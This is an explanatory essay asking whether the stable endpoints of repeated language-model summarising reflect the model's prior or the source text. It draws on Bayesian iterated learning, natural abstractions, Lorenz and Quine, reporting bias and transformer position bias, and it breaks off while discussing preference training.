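# If a language model's prior was learned from the world, does it still matter whether a summary reflects the prior or the source?

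## Repeated summarising, priors and the question at issue

Repeated summarising means giving a language model a text to summarise, then giving it its own summary to summarise, and so on. The output shrinks for a few rounds and then often settles into a form that further rounds hardly change. That stable form may hold what was essential in the original text, or only what the model would write about almost any text of the same kind. The difference matters to people who want to use stable summaries as evidence about how models represent the world. Much of the mathematics for thinking about this question comes from cognitive science research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

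Here is a short news item, invented for illustration:

> On Tuesday evening the ferry *Maren* ran onto a sandbank outside Havnsund after a gull's nest in the mast blocked the radar. All 43 passengers waded ashore. The captain, who was due to retire the next morning, stayed aboard until the tide lifted the ship.

A model might reduce this to "The ferry *Maren* ran aground near Havnsund when a nest blocked its radar, and all 43 passengers reached the shore safely." The next round might give "A ferry ran aground after a radar fault, and everyone reached the shore safely." The third gives "A ferry ran aground, but no one was hurt", and every later round repeats that sentence.

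Part of that last sentence comes from the text, since a ferry did run aground. But the item does not mention injuries, and somebody may have broken an ankle on the way to the beach. "Waded ashore" became "reached the shore safely", which became "no one was hurt", a phrase that ends many reports of minor accidents. The clause about injuries may therefore reflect the model's habits of phrasing, which it learned from its training data. If most ferry groundings end without injury, the clause also reflects something true about ferry groundings, although the model did not get it from this item.

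The source is the news item that starts the chain. Each output in the chain becomes the next input, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. The endpoint is whatever the chain settles into.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Probability theory has a standard way to separate what a learner brings to a text from what the learner takes from it. A learner's prior is the set of probabilities the learner gives to the possibilities before seeing the source. For example, a reader who knows that one ferry grounding in five injures somebody, but has heard nothing yet about a particular grounding, gives a probability of 0.2 to "somebody was hurt" and 0.8 to "nobody was hurt".

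Now a one-line message arrives, and its tone is grave. If somebody was hurt, a message has a grave tone nine times in ten; if nobody was hurt, one time in ten. Those figures are the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each possibility. Bayes' rule combines the two. Writing $h$ for a hypothesis and $d$ for the data,

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

The overall probability of a grave message is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, of which 0.18 comes from cases with real injuries. A reader who gets a grave message should therefore assign injuries a posterior probability (the probability after seeing the evidence) of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. A calm message would have lowered the probability of injuries to about 0.03.

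The same calculation in odds shows how the prior and the evidence trade off. The reader began at four to one against injuries, the grave message favoured injuries by nine to one, and the result is nine to four in favour. If the message had favoured injuries by only three to one, the reader would still have thought a harmless accident more likely. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, the cognitive scientists Griffiths and Kalish (2007) recommend thinking of a prior this way, as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis.

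### Fixed points, cycles and stationary distributions

In a chain of summaries, the model works only from the latest summary. A process like this, in which the next state depends only on the current one, is called a Markov chain. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models by treating each sentence as a state and keeping the model, prompt and decoding method fixed. Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, so the same input should always give the same output. Sampling draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

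A greedy chain can end at a fixed point, a text that the model returns unchanged, like the sentence about the ferry. Exact repetition is a strict test for longer texts, where a comma may go on moving after everything else has come to rest. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, therefore also count soft fixed points. In a soft fixed point, two rounds in a row each change less than 2 percent of the text, measured in single-character edits, and less than 3 percent of the word count. Language-model chains do reach such points, and quickly: GPT-5.5, revising abstracts of machine-learning papers with the temperature at zero, needed 2.6 rounds on average to arrive at an exact one. (The task was revision, with instructions to preserve all the technical content, so the figure bears on whether chains settle and much less on what summarising does to a source.)

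A chain can also end in a cycle between two wordings instead of settling on one. Geng and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rephrase "We begin with a prologue." It answered "We start with a prologue", rephrased that back to the original sentence, and kept alternating between the two.

With sampling, the wording may never stop changing, but how often each output appears can settle. A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities over outputs that another round leaves unchanged. A chain may have more than one. Geng and colleagues point out that the possible sentences may fall into several separate groups, each of which a chain can enter but never leave, and then the starting sentence affects where the chain ends up.

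### Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at its prior

Griffiths and Kalish studied what happens to a language when each generation learns it from the previous one. In their model, the first learner sees some data, such as a set of utterances, and computes a posterior probability for each possible language. The learner then picks a language at random according to those probabilities and produces new utterances from it. The next learner sees only these utterances and does the same. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner picks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

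The ferry reader can serve as a test. In a chain of readers with the same prior, each settles on "hurt" or "not hurt" by a random draw from the posterior, then sends the next reader a message in the fitting tone, with the same one-in-ten chance of the wrong tone. If the original sender believes that somebody was hurt, the first reader believes it with a probability of 63 percent, the second with 43 percent, the third with 32 percent and the tenth with 20.1 percent. If the original sender believes that nobody was hurt, the tenth reader believes that somebody was with a probability of 20.0 percent. Both chains have arrived at the prior of one in five, so a listener could learn almost nothing from the last message about what happened to the *Maren*.

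The proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain the hypotheses already follow the prior. The probability that the next learner adopts a particular hypothesis $h'$ is then

$$\sum_{d}P(h'\mid d)\sum_{h}P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=\sum_{d}P(h'\mid d)\,P(d)=P(h').$$

The inner sum, over every hypothesis the previous learner might have held, gives the overall probability of the data. Averaging the posterior over the data, weighted by that probability, returns the prior. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain, and it is the only one if the chain can eventually reach any hypothesis from any other.

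Griffiths and Kalish also recognised the procedure as a Gibbs sampler, a method statisticians already used to draw from the joint distribution of several quantities. The sampler redraws one quantity given the current values of the others, then redraws another, and so on. Here the two quantities are the hypothesis and the data, with joint probability $P(d\mid h)P(h)$. Each learner redraws the hypothesis given the data, then the data given the hypothesis. In the long run, the hypotheses therefore follow the prior, and the data follow the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution one gets by picking a hypothesis from the prior and producing an example of it. In a chain of texts, the data are the part an observer can read.

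Informally, the algebra comes out this way because the source enters the chain once, at the beginning, while the prior acts at every step. *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) compares the set-up with the party game of Chinese Whispers, or Telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes round a circle. For learners of this kind, the distribution of outcomes is predictable from the prior alone, although the comparison with the game suggests that the outcome should be unpredictable.

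### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that learners follow Bayes' rule and know how the data they see were produced. If a reader thinks grave messages are rare when they are common, the cancellation above does not hold. Whether a language model meets these conditions is partly an empirical question. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, apply the convergence result to GPT-4 based on earlier research that treats a model's use of its prompt as a form of Bayesian inference. Their design also makes the conditions easier to meet. In one of their chains, GPT-4 reads a man's current age and predicts how long he will live, and the experimenters' program then draws the next age at random from the years up to that prediction, so the program, not the model, supplies the likelihood. In a chain of summaries, the model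 both reads and writes, and nobody has ensured that the way it writes matches the assumptions behind the way it reads, so the theorem applies more loosely to summarising than to predicting lifespans.

All the learners must share one prior. That is a heavy idealisation for a chain of people, but a single language model meets the condition almost automatically, because it uses the same weights and prompt in every round.

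The long-run distribution matches the prior only if the learners also sample from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish show that the match disappears if each learner instead adopts the most probable hypothesis. In their example, two languages agree about half of all objects and speakers make an error 5 percent of the time. If one language has a prior probability of 60 percent, their formula puts its long-run share at about 95 percent. The share would be the same for any prior between 50 and 95 percent, so an observer who saw only the endpoint could not tell a slight preference from a strong one. The distortion is different for the ferry readers. If they always pick the likelier story, they believe the tone of the last message, and in the long run they believe there were injuries half the time, although the prior probability is one in five. Greedy decoding is closer to this kind of learner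 than to a sampling one, although choosing the most probable next word is not quite the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis.

No information from the world may enter the chain after it starts. If each reader of the ferry story could also telephone the harbour, the endpoint would depend on what had happened there. An ordinary chain of summaries meets this condition, but showing the model the original item again at each round would break it.

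Finally, the chain must be ergodic, meaning that it can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle through its states at a fixed period. If the ferry messages never had the wrong tone, a reader who got a grave message would be certain of injuries and would send another grave message, so the first sender's belief would last forever. A little noise restores convergence, but convergence can be slow. If one message in a hundred has the wrong tone, the probability that the tenth reader believes there were injuries is still 63 percent if the first sender believed it, and 9 percent if the first sender did not.

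This last condition is important for summaries because a greedy chain with many fixed points is not ergodic. The item about the *Maren* may end at one sentence and an item about interest rates at another, and no further rounds will move either chain to the other's endpoint. The theorem therefore cannot show that a stable summary has lost its source, only that a chain can settle while keeping nothing of the source. This makes stability alone poor evidence that anything has survived.

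### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers have a reason to hope for more from a stable summary. John Wentworth, who works on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend (AI alignment), set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Its first part is that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A shopkeeper on the next island needs to know whether the ferry is running, but not the position of every rivet in its hull. On Wentworth's account, these small summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use. The second part is that many different kinds of mind or machine will learn to use approximately the same summaries, which is why he calls them natural. In a shorter statement, Wentworth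 adds that something like this has to be true pretty often for science to work as it does.

A stable summary looks like a small example of a natural abstraction. Each round of summarising discards information, and the endpoint is what remains. If many differently worded accounts of one accident end at the same sentence, or if two separate models reduce one account to the same sentence, that sentence may seem to be the abstraction that the event itself makes natural. Repeated summarising would also be an easy way to look for natural abstractions, since anyone with access to a model can do it.

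The convergence result offers a rival explanation for the same observation. Learners who share a prior end in the same distribution whatever they began with, and two models that learned from similar text may well have similar priors. Agreement between endpoints could then come from the models alone. On this view, an experimenter has to rule out the prior as the cause before treating a stable summary as a discovery about the event, and the summary seems to reflect either the prior or the world.

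Griffiths and Kalish warn against assuming that a prior is always something a learner was born or built with. In their account, it includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as memory limits, the general bias of a learning method, and data from other domains. The ferry readers had a prior of one in five because one in five groundings injures somebody. Their chain lost all trace of the *Maren* and ended with the true rate for ferries. Chains of real people can do something similar, as Lewandowsky and colleagues found with everyday quantities such as lifespans and film takings. A language model's prior also comes largely from text that people wrote about the world. If the prior was learned from the world, does it still make sense to ask whether a summary reflects the prior or the world?

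## The argument from a learned prior, premise by premise

Anyone who thinks that the question no longer makes sense is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The endpoint of a chain of summaries depends mainly on the model's prior.
2. The model learned its prior from text.
3. The text carries regularities of the world.
4. What a learner acquires from a regularity reflects that regularity.

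The conclusion of the learned-prior argument is that endpoints reflect world structure, meaning regularities in the world that hold whether or not anyone writes about them. In the case of the *Maren*, the last summary ends with "no one was hurt" because the model assigns that ending a high probability for ferry groundings. It does so because many accident reports in its training data ended that way, which in turn is because most groundings are harmless.

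### What the premises support

For the idealised learners of Griffiths and Kalish, the first premise is a theorem. For real summaries it is an empirical claim, and it could be false for a greedy chain with many fixed points. Even where the premise is true, an endpoint can depend on the prior without reproducing it. Learners who always adopt the likeliest hypothesis can exaggerate a slight preference. Similarly, a summariser that always writes the most common ending will write "no one was hurt" about every ferry grounding, although one in five injures somebody. Each of these summaries reflects a true regularity, but someone who read a hundred of them would conclude that ferry groundings never hurt anyone.

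The second premise is largely right, although a model's architecture and training procedure also shape what it expects. A model that summarises a ferry accident report has expectations about accidents and also about summaries, such as how long they are and how they usually end. It learned both from text, but only its expectations about accidents are directly informative about ferries.

The third premise is hard to deny in general. The words "ferry" and "harbour" occur together because ferries use harbours. But writers choose what to write about, so how often an event at sea appears in print may differ from how often it happens.

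The fourth premise depends on what "reflects" means. In a weak sense, a learned expectation reflects a regularity if a different regularity would have produced a different expectation. Tree rings reflect the weather in this sense because drier summers would have made narrower rings, although nobody can tell from a ring how many days it rained. The model's expectation about ferries probably does too. If most groundings injured people, the reports would have recorded the injuries, and the model would have learned another ending. In a stronger sense, an expectation reflects a regularity only if it matches the regularity accurately. The fourth premise does not guarantee this, since a learner can acquire an expectation because of a regularity and still get the rate wrong.

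### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The weak sense supports the modest conclusion that endpoints carry information about the world. A person who knew nothing about ferries could learn from a collection of endpoints that ferries sometimes run aground and that the passengers are usually unharmed. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss an endpoint as an artefact of the model just because the prior dominates it.

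The strong conclusion, that it does not matter whether a summary reflects the prior or the source, does not follow from the four premises. It also requires the premise that information about the world is equally good whether it came from this source or from everything the model had read before.

That further premise fails in a simple case. Suppose a hundred ferries run aground and twenty of the accidents injure somebody. Each ship sends a message, and nine times in ten its tone correctly indicates whether anyone was hurt. One clerk never opens the messages and always records "no one was hurt". He is right 80 times but misses all twenty accidents with injuries. A second clerk goes by the tone and is right 90 times, catching eighteen of the twenty and raising eight false alarms. The first clerk's records don't help someone decide where to send a doctor, even though it is true that most of the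 accidents injured nobody.

The first clerk writes down a general expectation, which is what someone would say about this kind of case without having seen the source. Such an expectation can be well founded, and it is the best available guess about a ship that has sent no message. But it is the same for every ship, so it can't be used to distinguish one accident from another.

### Inherited expectations in Lorenz and Quine

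A version of the learned-prior argument is much older than language models. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant held that space, time and causality are forms that the human mind brings to experience, and that they therefore reveal nothing about things as they are in themselves. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), agreed that these forms precede an individual's experience, but argued that they evolved. A horse's hoof suits the steppe before the horse is born, and a fish's fin suits the water before the fish hatches, because each evolved as earlier generations coped with that ground or water. Lorenz thought the brain's ways of ordering experience had the same kind of history, and called them "inherited working hypotheses".

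Lorenz thought the fit between mind and world came from adaptation, as did the fit between a fish's fin and water. No ancestral fish had to find out anything about water and hand the knowledge down. He therefore rejected describing this as the species learning from experience what the individual knows in advance, and he considered talk of "species experience" completely misleading.

Lorenz accepted something like the modest conclusion. He thought every detail in an animal's picture of the world corresponds to something real, but he also held that some features of the picture come from the apparatus that makes it. In cross-stitch embroidery, a round animal is made of small squares. If one square sticks out from a straight edge, something in the animal's outline really lies there, but the squareness comes from the stitching. Only a finer mesh could show whether the outline fills the whole square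 or just a corner of it. Lorenz took the evolution of the apparatus as a reason to keep asking which features come from it, and to study this by comparing species.

Lorenz also compared thinking that has lost touch with its objects to a dredging machine that works without friction "only as long as it runs empty, counting its own shovels". When the shovels dig into soil the machine groans, and he valued the noise because it comes from contact with the real world. In a chain of summaries, the model reads the source only in the first round. After that it summarizes its own text, which is one reason the changes soon die down.

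The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, reached a related view by considering induction, the practice of predicting new cases from old ones. To generalise from a few cases, a learner needs some sense of which things are alike. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If everything seemed equally alike to the animal, it could never form a habit, so some standard of similarity must come before learning. Quine argued that this innate standard tends to produce correct predictions because natural selection favoured standards that do.

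In a passage reprinted in the Evolving Thoughts blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine credits natural selection with people's sense of similarity only insofar as that sense fits the regularities of nature, and he did not think it always does. People notice colour at once, which helps them tell safe food from poisonous food, but scientists found that many of the important regularities lie elsewhere. By trial and error, people regrouped things into kinds that supported better predictions. On this account, inquiry starts from inherited standards, which learners gradually revise as they meet new cases. A chain that ends at the prior goes in the opposite direction, starting with a particular case and drifting back to the model's earlier expectations.

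The strong conclusion also has a philosophical counterpart. In an essay on Quine, Hubálek (2025) heads a section "Dissolving Realism and Idealism into Each Other" and opens it with a note that attributes the dissolving to natural selection. Realists hold that the order people find in things exists independently of the mind, and idealists hold that the mind supplies it. If the world shaped the mind that does the ordering, the choice between these positions matters somewhat less. That may be fair as a general account of where human categories come from, but it does not apply to single occasions. Even if evolution has given someone excellent colour vision, one can still ask whether she looked at a particular berry or guessed its colour.

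### Rewarding survival and rewarding prediction

Lorenz and Quine both argue that an inherited expectation should suit the world because it is useful to the organism. Language model training, in its basic form, instead rewards predicting text. This difference makes the learned-prior argument stronger in one way and weaker in another.

It makes the argument stronger because a useful expectation need not be an accurate one. Suppose a rustle in the grass means a predator one time in fifty. Running away costs a grazing animal a minute of its meal, and staying may cost its life. Natural selection will then favour animals that run every time, although an animal with accurate expectations about rustles would be calm about most of them. Prediction training discourages this kind of exaggeration. It adjusts the weights to make the average of $-\log p$ as small as possible, where $p$ is the probability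 that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a phrase follows in a fraction $q$ of cases and the model gives it a probability $p$, the average penalty for predicting whether it will follow is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. Let 80 percent of accident reports end with "no one was hurt". With natural logarithms, a model that gives this ending a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50, and a model that gives it 0.99 has one of 0.93. The training therefore pushes the model towards the true frequency, at least until a greedy decoding rule throws the frequency away.

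The weakness is that $q$ is a frequency in text. A fin is in direct contact with water, so a badly shaped fin slows the fish down whatever anyone believes about water. A language model trained on accident reports has contact only with the reports, not with ferries. If reporters habitually write "no one was hurt" before anyone has checked, a model that predicts the phrase gets a low penalty even if someone was hurt. Prediction training corrects a mistake about the world only if the mistake also leads to wrong predictions about what people wrote.

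The expectations are also passed on differently. Evolving Thoughts holds that Quine is roughly right, but adds that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves, let alone beliefs. In science, by contrast, each generation passes beliefs with definite content to the next. A language model is more like a student of science than a newborn animal, because it acquires its expectations from what people have recorded. Lorenz's objection to "species experience" therefore does not apply to it. This helps the second premise, since text can teach a model the injury rate for ferry groundings and no instinct could, but it also means the model can learn mistakes in that text.

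The last difference is in how much agreement counts as evidence. Lorenz argued that when very different species have adapted to the same regularity by different means, this strengthens belief in the regularity, as similar accounts from several independent witnesses strengthen a judge's belief. Fishes, reptiles, birds, mammals and cephalopods, for example, separately developed fins for moving through water. Two language models that trained on much of the same text are not independent in this way, so their agreement that groundings are usually harmless adds little to what that text reported.

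### Three questions inside "prior or world"

The question whether a summary reflects the prior or the world runs together at least three others:

- Did the content come from this source, or from everything else that the model has learned?
- Does the content derive from the world, or from something else, such as the way the training works?
- Would any capable learner have arrived at it, or did this particular training happen to produce it?

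These questions can have different answers for the same summary. Suppose the summary of the *Maren* says "no one was hurt" because most groundings are harmless. The clause then derives from the world, and other learners with good accident records would expect the same thing, but it did not come from this source. If the summary includes the clause only because editors like to close on a reassuring note, the clause still did not come from the source, and it reflects editors' habits more than facts about ferries. "A ferry ran aground" did come from the source, and almost any reader would have kept it.

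The learned-prior argument is about whether the content comes from the world. To the extent that its second and third premises hold, much of the content of a prior-driven endpoint does come from the world, so it is wrong to assume that "from the prior" means "made up".

The argument can't be used to show that the content came from this source, because its first premise is that the content came mainly from elsewhere. As the prior determines more of the endpoint, the endpoint becomes better evidence of what the model has learned about the world in general, and weaker evidence about the text that started the chain. Supporters of the strong conclusion need the first premise to be true, so they have to accept this weaker link to the source.

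The argument also doesn't establish that other learners would arrive at the same content. An expectation can come from the world and still be an accident of one learner's history. Lorenz kept a greylag goose that slept in his room, up two flights of stairs. On its first evening in the house, the young bird took fright and ran past the bottom step to a large window, because many birds head for the light when alarmed. It left the window and came to the landing where Lorenz wanted it only after it had calmed down a little. From then on, the goose detoured to the window on its way to bed, although the detour shrank over the next two years. One evening the goose was late and in a hurry, and it went straight up. On the third step it stopped, gave a warning call, walked back down, made its detour and then climbed the stairs calmly.

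The goose learned both parts of its route, the stairs and the detour to the window, from the world. Any goose would have had to learn the stairs to reach the room, but only one with the same first evening would have learned the detour. A language model's prior may likewise mix expectations that any model would need with ones that reflect only its particular training, and knowing that all of them came from experience does not help to tell them apart.

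Agreement among learners doesn't prove that what they agree on comes from the world, either. Everyone who embroiders a round animal in cross-stitch makes it out of squares, because they all use the same technique. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis requires that learners agree and that the world is the reason they agree. A learned prior makes the hypothesis more plausible for kinds of event, since "a ferry ran aground, but no one was hurt" may be a good abstraction of ferry groundings as a class. But if the model would have written that sentence about any grounding, it isn't an abstraction of what happened to the *Maren*.

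### Why a summary without a prior is impossible

A better argument for the strong conclusion starts from what reading requires rather than where the prior came from. No one can read a source without a prior. To understand that 43 passengers waded ashore, a reader has to know that people can wade only in shallow water. To keep the blocked radar and drop the captain's retirement, a summariser needs expectations about what causes accidents and what readers want to know. Even "a ferry ran aground", which plainly comes from the item, is in the endpoint because the summariser's prior made it seem important. Quine's point about similarity also implies that a reader with no prior sense of what resembles what could not learn from the text at all, and so would not read it more faithfully.

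Making the prior neutral does not help. Suppose a reader of the ferry messages tries to begin with no opinion by giving every possibility equal probability. If the possibilities are "somebody was hurt" and "nobody was hurt", the prior probability of injuries is one half, and a grave message raises it to 0.90. If they are "nobody was hurt", "one person was hurt" and "several people were hurt", the prior probability of injuries is two thirds, and the same message raises it to about 0.95. The reader treats all the possibilities alike in both cases, but the conclusions differ because the way the reader divides the possibilities is already part of the prior.

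If every word of a summary depends on the prior, it seems pointless to ask which words came from the prior and which came from the source. The idea of a summary free of the prior is incoherent, so an experimenter cannot subtract the model's expectations and keep only what the source contributed. On this view, the useful question is whether the prior is good, and a prior learned from a great deal of text about the world is fairly good.

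Most of this is correct. We cannot in general sort the words of a summary into those that belong to the prior and those that belong to the source, so it would be careless to pose the original question as if we could. But we can still ask how the prior and the source each affect the summary. Similarly, a rectangle's area depends on both its length and its width, and no part of it belongs to the width alone, but we can still find out how the area changes when only the width changes.

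We can do the same with a source. The ferry readers all had the same prior, yet the first reader drew very different conclusions from a grave message than from a calm one. By the tenth reader, it made almost no difference which message had started the chain. This comparison doesn't require a reader without a prior, because it keeps the prior fixed and varies only the source.

For the news item, an experimenter could add that two passengers broke their legs on the way ashore, change nothing else, and run the chain again with the same model and prompt. If the new endpoint mentions injuries, the lack of reported injuries in the original item affected the first endpoint. If the new endpoint still ends with "no one was hurt", the clause would have been there whether or not those passengers broke their legs. The change has to be relevant to the summary, because a good short summary could stay the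 same if the experimenter only renamed the ship.

Whether the clause is true does not settle the matter. Suppose nobody on the *Maren* was hurt. Two models could then produce the same true sentence about the accident, although only one would have mentioned the broken legs, and an experimenter could not tell which one by comparing the sentences.

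## What a language model's prior contains besides the world

The ferry reader inferred her figure of one grounding in five from many earlier accidents before she applied it to a new one. Training a language model is, roughly, a similar inference from a very large amount of text. Bayes' rule for training shows what goes into the resulting prior:

$$p(\theta\mid D,A)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid A).$$

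Here $\theta$ is a complete setting of the model's weights, which determines the probability the model gives to any text. $D$ is the training text, and $A$ is the architecture (the way the network's computations fit together) along with the training procedure. $p(\theta\mid A)$ is the probability of a setting given only the architecture and procedure, before any training. $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability a model with those weights gives to the training text. The formula uses $\propto$, meaning "proportional to", because it leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

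This is an idealisation, since training normally ends with one setting of the weights, not with probabilities over many, and nobody can write down $p(\theta\mid A)$ for a real network. But pretraining does push $p(D\mid\theta)$ upwards, because it lowers the average of $-\log p$ over the training text, which is smallest when $p(D\mid\theta)$ is largest.

Suppose a learner starts out expecting even odds of injury in a grounding, as firmly as if it had already seen ten groundings, five of them with injuries. After ten real reports, two with injuries, its estimate is 7 in 20, or 35 percent. After a thousand reports, two hundred with injuries, its estimate is 205 in 1,010, or 20.3 percent. The evidence grows with the amount of text while the initial bias stays the same size, so built-in bias matters most where the text contains little evidence.

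More text does not correct a skew in the text itself. Suppose that newspapers report every grounding with injuries but only a quarter of the harmless ones. Out of a hundred groundings, readers then hear about twenty with injuries and twenty without. The learner's estimate will approach 50 percent, and every further report brings it closer to that wrong figure. In general, if an event $e$ has probability $p(e)$ in the world and writers report it with probability $r(e)$, its share of the reports is

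$$q(e)=\frac{p(e)\,r(e)}{\sum_{e'}p(e')\,r(e')}.$$

Training a model to predict text moves it towards $q$. The learned-prior argument holds only if $q$ is close to $p$, or at least varies with $p$ in a way somebody can interpret.

### Regularities that text carries

Text carries a good deal of information about the world. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) examines the output of Knext, a program that extracts simple general claims from text. From sources that included Wikipedia, newswire and weblogs, Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Someone who knew no astronomy and believed the more common claim would have been right.

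Language models pick up regularities of this kind too. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), impossible events hardly ever appear in training text, and models correctly give them low probabilities. The models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, because people discuss unusual events at length and say little about ordinary ones. However, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models, which have had only the basic training on text, and found that their predictions do not reliably separate even impossible events from improbable ones.

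Text indirectly conveys some facts that nobody would bother to state. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" indicates that dropped glasses often do break. Likewise, the "but" in the endpoint of the *Maren* chain, "A ferry ran aground, but no one was hurt", would be an odd choice if nobody ever expected injuries. A reader who looked only at what such summaries assert would conclude that groundings are harmless, though noticing the "but" would make them suspect otherwise.

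### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the possible discrepancy between reality and its description in text. Knext extracted the claim "a person may have eyes" almost a million times, but "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time".

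Their comparison of crashes comes closest to the ferry case. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million. But the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, so a reader who judged the danger by the number of mentions would wrongly think planes were more dangerous. The web pages also describe crashes from other years and countries, so the figures don't measure the bias exactly, but a motorcycle was about 650 times more likely to crash over the same distance.

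Two habits produce much of this pattern. People leave out what their listeners can already assume, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be as informative as necessary and no more. They also report what they care about, even when it is unsurprising. Harmless accidents are common, but "no one was hurt" still appears in many accident reports because readers want to know about the passengers. Readers care less about gulls, so a report might never mention what happened to the nest in the mast, and that omission would not be evidence that the eggs survived.

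An omission can also mislead a system that reasons correctly from the data it has. Gordon and Van Durme repeat an anecdote about Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, which once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous because its builders had entered only famous people from that period.

Whether a language model inherits the bias depends on the model and the topic. Much of the early work was about colours, since people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected typical colours directly from people, because an earlier test had taken its correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia, which have the same bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) noted that earlier studies had repeatedly found smaller models such as GPT-2 to exaggerate the bias, but its own tests of GPT-3 and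 PaLM suggested that very large models overcome some forms of it. A large model can draw on indirect evidence, such as comparisons and presuppositions, as well as on which words appear next to each other. But *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with people and language models, that in most settings the models still lacked the common knowledge needed to judge how typical an event is.

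The clearest evidence about the cause comes from models that combine images and text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of web images that such models learn from, use words such as "left of" or "under" to describe where things are. They then asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the ordinary instructions of an existing dataset, 2 percent of the captions mentioned something absent from the picture, and 2 percent placed the scene before or after some event. When the instructions asked for these details, the shares rose to 52 and 44 percent. Since the photographs didn't change, the increase came entirely from what people chose to write.

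Kamath and colleagues also tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, that differed in size and amount of training data. More data and larger models did not improve its answers about spatial relations or about before and after. That fits the ferry example, in which extra reports only made the learner surer of the wrong rate. Several commercial models did much better, and OpenAI's o1 reached 98 percent on spatial relations. On captions that say what an object is not, o1 had the best score, 65 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The companies do not publish their training data, so it is unclear whether those models overcame the bias through scale or learned from text that people had written to fill the gaps.

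Text therefore carries many of the world's regularities, but not at the rates at which they occur. A model's expectation about ferry groundings depends both on how often groundings injure people and on how editors choose stories. The summary alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Built-in bias before any training text

The learned-prior argument also assumes that the model learned its prior from text, which is true of most of the prior but not of the factor $p(\theta\mid A)$. One part of that factor is now fairly well understood. Most current language models are transformers, networks whose layers repeatedly update the representation of each word by mixing in information from other words. In the usual design, a word can draw only on itself and the words before it, a restriction called causal masking. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues,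 2025) proved that under this restriction attention shifts towards the first word as layers accumulate, whatever the text is about. The first word influences later words both directly and through every word in between.

Suppose that in each layer of a language model, every word in a three-word text draws equally on itself and on all the words before it. After one layer, the third word gets a third of its information from each word. After two layers, it gets 61 percent from the first word, 28 percent from the second and 11 percent from itself. After three layers, the first word's share rises to 79 percent.

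Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each word's representation past the layer unchanged. If half of each update is the word's previous representation, the shares after two layers become 32, 24 and 44 percent, so the first and last words count for more than the middle one. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this U-shape for long texts and deep networks, and reports finding it in two kinds of model, Qwen2 and GPT-2, while their weights were still random. A trained Qwen2 model had the same overall shape, plus sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, which it had learned from data. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the U-shape to causal masking and residual connections, together with how models encode word order.

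Chowdhury measured how strongly a change at each position affects the network's final state, and does not claim that this directly measures how well a model retrieves facts. We therefore cannot use the result to estimate how often a summariser drops something from the middle of a report. The result also concerns how a model processes text rather than the probability it assigns to injuries, so it belongs to the prior only in the broad sense of Griffiths and Kalish, which covers memory limits as well as expectations. In that sense, it is a clear example of a tendency that models do not learn from text, and it is common to models with this design. If two transformers both keep the opening of a report and drop the middle, they may agree because they share that design.

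### How later training changes the prior

Developers rarely release a model straight after its basic training. They usually go on to train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then often on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, which is called preference training. A standard method of preference training rewards answers that people would rate highly and penalises the model for moving away from where it started. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the best solution is

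$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

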